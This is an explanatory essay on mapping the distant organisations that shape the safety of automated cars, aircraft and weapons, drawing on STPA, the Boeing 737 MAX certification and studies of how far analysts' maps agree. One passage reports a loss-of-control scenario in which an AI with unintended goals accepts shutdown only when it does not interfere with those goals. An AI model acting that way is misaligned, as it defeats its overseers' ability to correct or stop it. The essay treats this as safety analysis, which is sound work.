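- Hazard: the car gets too close to a person to stop in time.
- Constraint: the car must keep enough distance to stop for any person in its path.

Leveson and Thomas warn against including a cause in the description of a hazard. An analyst who writes "brake failure" will look for faults in the brakes, and may never consider the team that decided which crossings to rehearse. They also advise against the word "unsafe", which leaves open what counts as unsafe, and suggest limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards.

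The system boundary encloses whatever the designers can partly control. Engineers at a nuclear plant, for instance, can control whether radioactive material escapes, but not the wind. This narrow boundary works well for stating hazards, because the hazard describes only the car. The people who might prevent the hazard appear above the car in the drawing.

### Commands down, feedback up

The drawing is called a control structure. It consists of controllers and the things they control, and most of the boxes are both. Height stands for authority, so commands run down the page and feedback runs back up. A rough version for the late-braking car looks like this:

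```
Legislature
   |  laws, budget               ^  reports, hearings
   v                             |
Regulator
   |  approvals, recall orders   ^  test results, crash reports
   v                             |
Carmaker
   |  software updates           ^  driving logs, complaints
   v                             |
Car and driver
```

Each controller has rules for deciding what to do and a set of beliefs about what it controls, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. A regulator that wrongly believes the cars brake on time won't order a recall, even if its rules are good.

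The arrows stand for information, not physical connections. An arrow from the regulator to the carmaker means that the regulator has a way to send the carmaker an order. The analyst still has to ask whether the regulator will send it and whether the carmaker will follow it.

Commands are usually easier to list than feedback. Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback by asking what each controller is responsible for, what it must know to do that, and what feedback would provide that information. In their example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it must detect skids, which it can do from wheel speeds. The same reasoning works for institutions. A regulator responsible for ordering recalls must know whether a car model brakes late unusually often. It needs reports of crashes and near misses, and also the distance the cars have driven, so that it can calculate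 how often these events occur per kilometre.

The first drawing can be crude. Leveson and Thomas start with a single box for a flight crew of two or three pilots and add detail only where the analysis needs it.

### One link in full: regulator to carmaker

Suppose the regulator can order the carmaker to recall its cars and correct the braking software. This order is one command on the arrow from the regulator to the carmaker. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways a command can be hazardous, and each has a counterpart for the recall order.

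| What goes wrong | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| The regulator doesn't give the command | Cars brake late for people at night, and nobody orders a recall |
| The regulator gives a command that does harm | The old software was sound, but its hurried replacement brakes for shadows, and cars behind run into it |
| The command comes too early or too late | The carmaker has to issue a fix before its engineers understand the fault, or the order arrives after another winter of dark evenings |
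| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The regulator closes the case when half the cars have the new software, or keeps emergency braking switched off long after the fix works |

The next step is to explain each row. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, offers prompts about what the controller wrongly believed, what was wrong with its decision rules, and why it received bad feedback. Several explanations could fit the missing recall:

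- The regulator believes the fault is rare because it counts crashes but not near misses.
- The carmaker reports the crashes as driver error, since the driver was supposed to be watching the road.
- The regulator's own procedure requires a number of similar deaths before it opens a case.
- The driving logs reach the regulator, but it employs nobody who can read them.

A good order can also fail after the regulator sends it. The carmaker may challenge it in court, or owners may ignore the update.

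Who could act depends on the explanation. A legislature could require reports of near misses, and whoever sets the regulator's budget could pay for someone to read the logs. If owners ignore updates, dealers could install them at the next service. Each of these acts passes the inclusion test, so analysing a single arrow can reveal agents not yet listed.

The analyst then turns each bad command into a requirement. For the last row of the table, the regulator must not close a recall until it has evidence that nearly all the affected cars have the corrected software. Meeting this requirement takes more feedback, because somebody has to count the updated cars and tell the regulator.

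### Channels of influence

Agents can influence a system by means other than orders. Leveson and Thomas count culture, insurance, the courts and self-interest as controls on safety, alongside government regulation. The table below lists nine channels of influence for an automated car, with the delay between the agent's decision and a change in the car or its driver. The delays are the author's rough estimates, and other industries may differ a lot.

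| Channel | Example | Usual delay | Feedback the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A carmaker sets the distance at which the car must detect a person | Months to years | Test results that include failures |
| Money | An investor pays for another year of testing | Months to years | What the company spent the money on and what it found |
| Parts and data | A supplier delivers a better camera or more pictures of people at night | Weeks for data, years for parts | How the part performs inside the finished car |
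| Standards | A committee agrees on a braking test for the whole industry | Several years | Incidents from many manufacturers |
| Certification | An authority admits a model to the road or withdraws its approval | Months to admit, days to withdraw | Evidence about the version people are driving |
| Updates | A carmaker changes the software in cars it has already sold | Days to weeks once a fix exists | How many cars have the update and how they behave with it |
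| Training | A dealer teaches a buyer what the automation can't do | Hours for one driver, years for all of them | How trained drivers react on the road |
| Liability | A court makes the carmaker pay a victim | Years | A reliable account of who could have prevented the harm |
| Public pressure | Newspapers report that drivers are misusing a feature | Days to months, through another channel | Whether the promised change took place |

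An agent that influences the system through a slow channel has to predict more. A committee whose standard takes five years to affect cars must guess what cars will be like in five years, while an engineer who can send an update next week can wait and see. But expectations can shorten the delay. A carmaker that fears a lawsuit may change its design long before a court rules, so liability can have its largest effect without a case being brought.

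Driver training is a simple remedy, but Calvert and colleagues accept that programmes take time to set up. As a stopgap, they suggest a short course and a mock exam when someone buys the car. They also describe a patent application by General Motors for a system that monitors learners as they drive and recommends actions to both the driver and the car. If such systems work, much of the training could arrive through the update channel and be quicker to change.

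### The Operational Process Design diagram

Calvert and colleagues' Operational Process Design diagram shows how influence reaches an automated car. The car is in the middle, controlled by driving software, a human driver or both. The boxes around it represent vehicle designers, government and regulators, society, and traffic and infrastructure.

A plain-language version by Calvert, Johnsen and George, in *Automated Vehicles*, also shows an external control agent, such as a traffic management centre. If double-parked vehicles block an automated car, its safety settings may stop it from crossing the solid line to get past. The centre can then give it permission to cross.

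Society puts pressure on government, government makes policy and regulations, and designers build and update the software. The car's interactions with its surroundings then produce feedback, which reaches the designers either directly, as shown on the left of the diagram, or through society and government, as shown on the right.

The designers' task appears as a formula:

Reasons(software) → Reasons(human) + *b*

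The reasons built into the software should match human reasons as closely as possible, with a safety buffer *b* for any mismatch. The buffer might be extra time for handing control to the driver, or a request for confirmation. The formula is only shorthand, because reasons aren't quantities and no one has defined how to add a buffer, such as extra time, to them.

This diagram is much quicker to use than STPA, since someone has already filled in the boxes for road traffic. It also handles public pressure better. In an STPA control structure, vertical position shows authority, and a newspaper has no authority over a regulator. The civil society groups in the algorithm-register study also lack authority, and de Troya and colleagues explain that these groups work by influencing those who have it. STPA can represent such influence with sideways arrows or other inputs, but an analyst who thinks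 only in commands may forget to include it.

The drawback is a loss of detail. One box holds every vehicle designer, so the diagram can't show a disagreement between the carmaker and its camera supplier. It also has no place for what each agent believes, and no step for working out how a regulation could do harm. *Automated Vehicles* partly fills this gap by having governments, carmakers and others name the actual organisations in each box, then discuss what would happen, and who would be responsible, if something went wrong. A sensible compromise is to start with the simpler diagram and apply STPA to the few links that seem most important.

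### Two routes to the same fix

The in-car entertainment cases of 2021 show both feedback routes at work. Mercedes-Benz found its own fault, while Tesla locked its games after press reports and a federal investigation. Drawn side by side, the routes are:

```
Mercedes-Benz:  cars -> Mercedes-Benz -> recall and new settings -> cars

Tesla:          cars -> press and public -> regulator
                     -> Tesla -> software update -> cars
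```

Tesla's route has two extra links, and either could have failed. Journalists might have ignored the story, or the regulator might have been busy with something else. The update came quickly once the investigation began, but by then drivers had been able to play games while the car was moving for roughly a year. Most of the delay therefore came from noticing the problem and deciding to act, so faster software engineering would have made little difference.

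STPA adds two details to this picture. The arrow from the regulator to Tesla should be labeled "investigation", because the regulator hadn't ordered a change when Tesla made one. And Tesla gave the first hazardous command when it made the games playable in moving cars. Its rule that only passengers could play was also a command, but it relied on bored drivers to obey, which they don't reliably do.

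Calvert and colleagues describe the Mercedes-Benz recall as unilateral. That is true of the events of 2021, but US law requires carmakers to report safety defects to the regulator, so legislators had already influenced Mercedes-Benz years earlier. A drawing of a single episode tends to miss this kind of influence. For every apparently voluntary act, it helps to ask what would have happened to the agent if it hadn't acted.

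The comparison also can't show that one company was more responsible than the other. Mercedes-Benz had enabled the displays by accident, while Tesla had chosen to allow the games. Companies are probably quicker to correct a mistake than to reverse a decision, whatever route the feedback takes.

### Layers and sideways links

A system can also be influenced by organisations that don't know they are influencing it. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on local ferries with the engines off, the device worked as designed and disabled them. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry service came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. A diagram showing only the ferry operator and its regulator would have left out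 the rental company.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) draw AI systems with both kinds of link in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. A control loop at the bottom governs a process that contains an AI. Management, executives, regulators and the legal system can form further loops above it, each controlling the one below. Sideways arrows connect this whole structure to other systems containing AI, which might send it inputs, receive its outputs or try to control the same process. Barrett and colleagues also draw different control structures for different phases of an AI's life cycle.

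Their detailed analysis covers far less than the drawings. It considers one human controller and one process with an AI inside, during operation only. It treats the higher layers only as a source of safety constraints and omits the sideways links. Most distal agents are in the parts it doesn't analyze, so someone mapping those agents can borrow the layout but has to do the analysis themselves.

Barrett and colleagues examine one failure that begins in the higher layers, in which constraints never reach the company running the AI. Regulators may move more slowly than the technology, or their guidance may be too vague for the company to turn into a limit on what the system does. Perhaps no single body feels responsible for setting limits. Governments may also agree that limits are necessary but disagree about what they should be. The remedies differ, since clearer drafting would fix vague guidance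 but would not resolve a disagreement over values.

Barrett and colleagues expect commands given at the wrong time or for too long to be especially hard to prevent, because an AI can act much faster than its human controllers. They also take seriously the warning against assuming that an AI will obey. In one of their scenarios, an AI has different goals from those its designers intended, and accepts a shutdown command only when shutting down doesn't interfere with its own goals. If an advanced AI could not be controlled, no control structure would be effective, but they argue that trying to draw one could still be useful because it might persuade the designers not to build the system.

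### Whether two analysts draw the same map

If two careful people draw different maps of the same system, acting on either map is risky. Most of the evidence on whether analysts' maps agree comes from accident analysis, where researchers have tested two methods related to STPA. AcciMap, which Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, places the factors behind an accident on levels, from government down to equipment, and draws links between them. STAMP-CAST uses the same kind of control structure as STPA but applies it to accidents that have already happened.

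Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, compared four analyses of the Sewol ferry accident in South Korea. The two AcciMap analyses shared 38% of their causal factors, and the two that used the control-structure approach shared 65%. The overlap between the two methods was 8%. The first two figures suggest that a more structured method produces more agreement, but each comes from a single pair of analyses.

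*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports a larger test. Thirty people who worked in safety or related fields analysed the 2018 collision in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. They received training, spent an hour on each method, and repeated everything four weeks later. The researchers supplied the causes, so participants did not have to identify them. For AcciMap, participants placed 37 factors on eight levels and drew the links between them. For STAMP-CAST, they received a finished control structure with 14 commands and feedback routes, matched 17 factors to these, and classified each failure.

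The simplest measure of agreement was the hit rate, H / (H + M), where H is the number of choices that two analyses share and M is the number that appear only in the second. The researchers considered a hit rate above 0.8 acceptable.

| Task | Same person, four weeks apart (mean) | Two different people (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: placing factors on levels | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| AcciMap: drawing links | 0.36 | 0.27 |
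| STAMP-CAST: matching factors to commands and feedback | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| STAMP-CAST: classifying the failure | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Oddly, people agreed with each other more than with themselves when classifying failures. This may be because the right-hand column covers only ten of the more experienced participants, after their second round of training.

The hit rate ignores false alarms (FA), which are choices found only in the first analysis. The researchers therefore also used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which includes these and the correct rejections (CR), the options that both analyses left out:

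MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship, the median agreement between different people was 0.31 for AcciMap and 0.49 for STAMP-CAST. AcciNet, a newer method that organises the analysis around tasks, scored 0.34.

People agreed least when drawing links, even with their own earlier work. This result matters most here because a map of influence is mainly a set of links. STAMP-CAST did better, but its users started with a diagram in which someone else had already drawn the links. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* acknowledges that the results would have been worse if participants had drawn their own. However, only two of the thirty participants rated their prior expertise in STAMP-CAST as medium or high, and experts might agree more.

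The same paper summarises a study by Igene, Johnson and Long (2022), in which three teams used AcciMap on a healthcare case and drew 15, 31 and 21 links. The teams agreed more about the factors closest to the physical work than about those at the organisational level, which is a problem for anyone mapping distal agents.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared trained participants' accident analyses with those of experts and found a weak to moderate match for all three methods. Practitioners who repeated their own STPA analyses were also only weakly to moderately consistent. All this evidence is thin, and none of it directly tests the task of finding distal agents and drawing the links from scratch.

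Combining several people's work may help. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individuals predicted risks poorly with a related method, but that validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their answers. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real risks. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns, however, that pooling unreliable analyses also collects their errors.

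Two or three people should draw separate maps and pool the agents they find, but keep a link only if someone can point to a document, an interview or an event that supports it. Links need this evidence because a false one can send a safety team to the wrong organisation, while an extra agent does little harm because the inclusion test can remove it later.

### Signs of a bad diagram

Some faults are visible before the detailed analysis starts. The most common is probably a command with no feedback. For example, a regulator that approves a car and never hears about it again can't know whether to withdraw the approval. Information can also reach someone who can't act on it. A complaints desk may hear about late braking every day but have no way to contact the engineers.

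Leveson and Thomas also look for two controllers that can give conflicting commands to the same thing, with no way to resolve the conflict. For example, a road authority might tell cars to pull onto the hard shoulder during an emergency while the carmaker's software does not allow them to stop there. Each rule may be sensible, and the conflict becomes obvious only when both arrows in the diagram end at the same car.

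Vague labels hide problems of this kind. An arrow labeled "oversight" could mean a yearly letter or the power to take every car off the road, so the analyst can't ask whether it came too late. Leveson and Thomas recommend labeling each arrow with the kind of command or information it carries. If nobody can say what an arrow carries, the influence it represents may not exist.

A diagram with only one box on each level is also suspicious, because real structures often have several controllers side by side. Whoever drew it quite possibly copied it from an organisation chart.

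Drawing an organisation as a single box can also hide where information fails to reach the people inside it who need it. Suppose a carmaker's test team has seen the car brake late in the rain, but the managers who set the release date never received the test report. If the diagram has one box for the carmaker, the feedback appears to have reached the managers too.

A first sketch can show a group, such as the flight crew, as a single box. The analyst should split the group when its members have different information or some can overrule others. Once the test team and the managers have separate boxes, it is easy to see that no arrow connects them.

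## What distal agents can change at design, testing and operation

Calvert asks who can influence a system during design, evaluation or operation, and the three answers usually differ too much to fit in one diagram. For example, an accurate diagram of the late-braking car from two years before its release would include no dealers or crash reports. An accurate diagram from two years after release could leave out the testing contractor, who has finished the job.

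### One drawing for each phase

*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate control structure for each phase of an air-taxi service. The taxi is an electric aircraft that takes off vertically, carries four to six passengers and flies from a London heliport to the aerodrome at Silverstone. It has a pilot and can't fly autonomously, but the same division into phases would work for an aircraft without a pilot.

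The first of the five drawings covers the approvals that organisations need before any flight, and the second covers preparations for a particular flight. The other three cover take-off, cruise and landing. The UK's aviation regulator appears only in the first drawing.

Elizebeth and colleagues identified 317 potentially unsafe commands and analysed the 110 with the highest priority, which led to 124 distinct high-priority requirements. They assigned 58 of these to the regulator, 40 to the landing sites, 17 to the air traffic service and 16 to the company operating the taxis, with some overlap. These results suggest that the regulator matters more than an analyst might conclude from a diagram of the flight alone.

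One unsafe command would be for the regulator to renew a landing site's licence after a poor risk assessment, while aircraft are using the site. This might happen because the licensing staff have too much work. The proposed remedy is to review the team's performance periodically. These staff are best placed to remove the danger before passengers are in the air.

The regulator's large share deserves some caution because the ranking took account of each controller's position in the hierarchy, which may have favoured whoever was at the top. Elizebeth and colleagues also treated the aircraft as a black box, so its manufacturer received none of the 124 requirements. All five phases begin after the aircraft is designed, and a sixth drawing for the design phase would probably have given the manufacturer many requirements.

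### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. Early on, people can change a technology cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Elizebeth and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in aviation. When safety work starts early, there is more freedom to alter the design, but analysts have fewer ways to model the risks of a half-developed concept.

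An engineer designing the late-braking car can move its camera in an afternoon by changing a drawing. After a crash, moving the camera means recalling every car. But during design, perhaps nobody knew that road spray would cover the lens.

The dilemma is worse for choices that are hard to reverse. A carmaker can replace software years after selling the car, but it can't easily replace the wiring, and a city can hardly move a metro tunnel. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. An analyst can apply this by marking the choices that will be hard to reverse and asking who will be present when somebody makes them. Mechanics and accident investigators often know how earlier models failed, but they normally appear on the map only at the operation phase. Inviting them to a design meeting is an easy way to get some of the missing knowledge early.

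### Before anything is built

Large buyers can have a lot of influence at this stage. In November 2011 the Indonesian airline Lion Air ordered 201 of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). US regulators didn't certify the aircraft until more than five years later. An airline ordering that many could probably have made extra safety equipment or pilot training a condition of the sale. A taxi company buying ten thousand cars might have similar power, unlike a family buying one.

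Armed forces can have more influence over design because they write the specification. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) examines the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Before engineers design a weapon, the department has already decided that the weapon must break off an attack or ask for further input if it can't complete the attack as its operator intended.

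Firlej and Taeihagh call this kind of influence indirect control, which concerns how far people can trust a system's performance. Direct control concerns how much the system depends on a person, such as someone who can override it. At the design phase, distal agents mostly exercise indirect control.

Funders choose which problems engineers work on and can insist that part of the budget goes to independent testing, but they can't guarantee that the work will succeed. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, writes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the US military had spent heavily for some 20 years on software to recognise moving targets, and it still raised too many false alarms. A funder has most influence just before the next payment, so it helps to know what evidence the funder will see by then.

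Standards bodies decide what an industry measures. If a committee agrees on a daylight-only braking test, carmakers have little reason to pay for a camera that works at night. A supplier decides what a component can do, and often knows its limits better than the company that buys it. A camera supplier could state in the data sheet that the camera performs poorly in heavy rain, so that the carmaker's engineers would see this before they set the confidence threshold at which the software brakes.

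### Who controls the tests

The evaluation phase depends on who chooses the tests, runs them, supplies the test environment and accepts the results. The supplier of the test environment is the easiest to overlook. If a company sells the carmaker a simulator in which rain never blurs the camera's image, the car can pass simulated rain tests because of that omission, and the test team and the regulator may not find out why.

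The agency that accepts the results can refuse to approve the car, but it depends on the other three. It can't object to a failure that nobody tested for, or to one that the test team saw and left out of the summary. An analyst should therefore ask whether the agency can add its own tests and see the raw results, and whether one company does several of the four jobs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The certification of the 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator gives most of these jobs to the manufacturer. Although the MAX was not autonomous, its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could put the aircraft into a dive.

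#### What the regulator delegated

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX in March 2017 as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The agency lets manufacturers' employees do part of the certification on its behalf. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the work on the MAX to Boeing, according to audit figures in Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included the plans for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered MCAS.

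Some delegation was probably unavoidable. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and World of Aviation reports that the FAA office overseeing the company had just 47 employees. But the people doing the delegated work worked for Boeing, and JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) describes how pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo led the company to cut costs and protect its production schedule. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the arrangement did not ensure that the delegated staff were independent enough. The FAA's own engineers also struggled to both certify the aircraft and oversee Boeing.

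#### What it didn't know

Boeing revised MCAS during development. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that the inspector general found the company hadn't submitted certification documents on the changes. Some people at the FAA knew about the revision because they took part in the flight tests. But the agency's certification engineers, and the staff who approved the level of pilot training, told the inspector general that they were unaware of it, according to Courthouse News. A diagram with a single box for the FAA would not show that the information reached some of its staff but not others.

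The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Investigators differ on how much of this was Boeing's fault. In the House committee's report, Democratic staff accused the company of withholding crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The inspector general put more weight on poor guidance and communication, and found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Both accounts can be true. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure points out that something was wrong with the rules if an aircraft that complied with them crashed twice in five months.

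#### What this did to its influence

The FAA kept its legal powers after delegation. It could still have refused the certificate, demanded that MCAS use both sensors, or required pilots to learn about the software. But most of the knowledge was at Boeing, and it was hard for FAA officials to use these powers on a danger they didn't know about. Few people, if any, had both the knowledge and the authority to act on it. The clearest example is the staff who approved the training, who had the authority to prepare pilots for MCAS but didn't know that it had changed.

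On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up. The FAA issued an emergency directive but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor and MCAS also brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing all 157 people on board.

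Boeing again influenced the evidence when the FAA tested a corrected aircraft. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that the company had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails. The FAA added one safeguard, a technical advisory board. According to a guide from Union College, such a board checks whether the agency's specialists have reviewed every major issue and whether the right FAA offices took part.

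The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them. Two are still listed as open. One would update the Changed Product Rule, which governs how much of a modified aircraft must meet current standards, so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs. The people who write this rule influence the design of every derivative aircraft, years before testing begins.

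### After release

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. China, the European Union and Canada had already done so, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). An analyst mapping the American certification process would have put the FAA at the top and might have omitted the Chinese regulator.

Regulators can also withdraw licences from companies. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had come from another Boeing 737, and Xtra Aerospace, a Florida firm, had rebuilt it. The FAA investigated Xtra after the crash, found ten years of inadequate records and revoked its repair certificate. A map of the MAX's design would not have included this firm. Lion Air was on a European blacklist from 2007 to 2016, so European officials had some influence over how an Indonesian airline ran its fleet, at least if it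 wanted to fly to Europe.

Recalls and updates let a manufacturer act on what it has learned since the sale, which eases Collingridge's dilemma for problems that software can fix. They work only if the manufacturer can still reach the product. A carmaker may have lost track of a car that is on its third owner, and a developer who has published an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall the copies. An update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because the testers examined a different version.

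An insurer can raise the price of cover, refuse to pay for certain uses or require a safety device. It can compare claims from many fleets, so it may notice a pattern of late braking before any single operator does. Comparing claims works well for frequent small accidents but badly for a case like the Boeing 737 MAX, which had no crashes to compare before the first one killed 189 people. Most insurers also have to wait until renewal to change the terms.

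Those who train users can teach only what the manufacturer has disclosed. Ethiopian Airlines was among the first airlines to buy a MAX simulator, but the captain of the aircraft that crashed had reportedly not trained on it. The airline could have trained him on the simulator, but not on software that Boeing had kept from pilots, as the House committee's staff say it did before the first crash.

Users can also inform one another. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported the warnings he had seen but not that the crew had cut the power, so the next crew took off without knowing the remedy. On a map, this is a missing arrow from one crew to the next, which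 the airline could have added by changing the reporting form.

### An autonomous weapon in all three phases

In military operations, the person who releases a weapon may contribute little to the decision, even when the aircraft has a pilot. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Merel Ekelhof's post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound on a rainy, overcast night.

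Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, a compound, with its coordinates, an estimate of the damage to civilians and a recommended choice of bombs. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already checked and approved the target. The pilot flies to the area and doesn't look for the compound, which is hidden by cloud. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

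Ekelhof concludes that control in such a mission is distributed across many people, most of whom are far from the weapon. She thinks it would be better to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions than to ask only whether the operator has meaningful control. Her example is a planned attack on a building, and she accepts that a pilot may do much more when a target appears unexpectedly.

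An autonomous weapon moves even more of the decisions away from the operator. In a scenario for the Modern War Institute, Lena Trabucco imagines an AI-enabled Reaper drone that detects enemy soldiers in a vehicle, predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and prompts its operator to approve a strike. The drone fires with one second left, while the operator is still thinking, and six civilians die.

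Asking whether the operator had control is not very informative here. It is more useful to ask who could have prevented the deaths at each phase:

- At the design phase, developers could have made the drone treat silence as a refusal. They also chose how it presents information. An operator who reads that a target is 95% likely to be an enemy may react differently from one who reads that there is a 5% chance it isn't.
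- At the evaluation phase, testers could have checked what happens when an operator hesitates. Legal advisers could have raised the same question in the review that international law requires of many states before they use a new weapon.
- At the operation phase, the campaign planner had authorised strikes in remote areas. The planner could have required a margin around any houses, or kept the drone out of the region.

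In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Trabucco warns that if legal advisers are absent while developers choose the training data, the developers end up making decisions about the laws of war, perhaps without realising it. Commanders decide where, when and against what a weapon may be used, and arrange training and maintenance for their units. They need to know how the weapon is likely to fail, but they don't need to write code. Operators can guide, watch and stop the weapon, though Trabucco thinks they may have the least control of anyone in the chain.

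The danger of distributing control is that everyone may assume somebody else has checked. The developer relies on the commander to keep the drone away from towns, and the commander assumes that it won't fire without an answer. Trabucco doesn't claim that the judgments made at each stage add up to meaningful control. Whether they do depends on what these people have told one another, so a map of the weapon needs arrows between the phases as well as within them.

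### Certification instead of control by an operator

Cummings goes further and argues that the demand for meaningful human control may be a red herring. She would replace it with "meaningful human certification", partly because people under pressure make bad decisions. In 1994 two American F-15s shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, after the pilots mistook them for Iraqi aircraft. A controller on a nearby radar plane had cleared the helicopters to be there, but a colleague on the same plane who was talking to the fighters didn't know. An official inquiry counted 130 human errors. Cummings doesn't think that giving someone in that position a button to press amounts to meaningful control.

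Cummings thinks people exercise the most meaningful control when they decide which targets to attack and under what conditions. She proposes certification at two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that the target is legitimate. At the design layer, manufacturers and the armed forces that buy from them must prove that the weapon can identify and attack such a target better than people can. She believes the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard when the targets are buildings on a good map. In 2019 she judged that weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets did not. In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), she argues that if a weapon did meet the standard, launching it might be more ethical than leaving the job to an error-prone human. She would also abolish US weapons manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

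Cummings wants to put much of the control at the strategic layer, but one of her own examples is a failure at that layer. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. The bomb went where people had sent it. Cummings replies that at least the line of accountability was clear, which is true, but clear accountability would not have prevented the deaths. She also admits that nobody has solved the problem of certifying a system that must cope with unforeseen conditions.

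Calvert answers that certification is a form of meaningful human control, not an alternative to it. The certifier is a person with a role in the system, so certification belongs under the tracing condition. The certifier also acts on the system from a distance and is therefore a distal agent. Calvert thinks Cummings was criticising an older version of meaningful human control, from before researchers had worked out how to apply it. He grants that certification outlines more clearly who is legally accountable.

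Calvert is right that the certifier belongs on the map, but being there doesn't give a certifier control. Tracing requires someone who understands what the system can do, and the FAA officials who certified the MAX did not understand MCAS. A certificate from people who don't understand the system is weak evidence, and it may do harm if it persuades everyone else to stop checking.

Calvert and Cummings still disagree about how much an operator adds once a system is certified. Cummings is probably right about decisions that people must make in a few seconds with poor information. For other decisions, the flight to Jakarta is a good argument for keeping a person involved, because certification had already failed and a pilot who knew what to do saved everyone on board. The subject also remains open in military policy. Deveraux (2026) identifies the use of lethal autonomous weapons as a gap in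 US policy and makes certification a pillar of a framework for filling it.

### When to redraw the map

Even if each phase has its own map, that map goes out of date before the phase ends. The table lists events that should prompt an analyst to check the map again.

| Event | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new supplier or repairer | Who knows the part's limits, and who inspects the work | Xtra Aerospace rebuilds a used sensor |
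| An update or redesign | Whether the tests still apply, and whether everyone who approved the old version knows about the new one | Boeing revises MCAS |
| A rule change | Who must now approve, report or inspect | The FAA updates the Changed Product Rule |
| A new place or purpose | Who controls the new surroundings, and who could be hurt there | A commander moves a weapon from a desert to a town |
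| An incident or near miss | Who is now willing to act, including any new campaign groups, and what nobody reported | Foreign regulators ground the MAX |

Minor updates are the hardest to handle, since a carmaker may send one every few weeks and nobody will redraw the map that often. Trabucco includes legal reviews of "substantially altered" weapons among a military commander's responsibilities. An analyst could sensibly use a similar threshold, redrawing the map only when an update changes when the system acts or what it can do. Someone other than the engineer who wrote the update should decide whether it meets that threshold.

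Elizebeth and colleagues found several cases in which a team that once did its job well could get worse as its workload grew, with no new supplier, rule or accident to draw attention to the decline. The map therefore also needs a scheduled review, perhaps once a year, in which somebody asks each agent whether they still have the staff and information to do what the map shows them doing.

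## Assessing how far each agent can shape the system

Agents are on the map because they can change something, but their abilities differ greatly. One agent might be able to fix the late braking in every vehicle within a week, while another would need two years and a new law. Calvert asks analysts to assess these abilities but does not say how.

### What capacity requires

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about AI systems that write software, gives a useful starting list of what someone blamed for a failure should have had: authority to halt the action, access to the relevant system state, tools to change it and time to intervene. If any of these was missing, the organisation has assigned responsibility to whoever was closest rather than to whoever had control.

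All four conditions apply to distal agents too, although these agents usually learn the state of the system through reports and logs. They must also understand what they are changing and be willing to change it. The analyst can check each of these six requirements with a question and a piece of evidence.

| Requirement | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | May the agent make, order or block the change? | The law or contract that grants the power, and an occasion when the agent used it |
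| Means | Does the agent have the staff, money and tools? | A budget, and a demonstration that a change reaches the cars |
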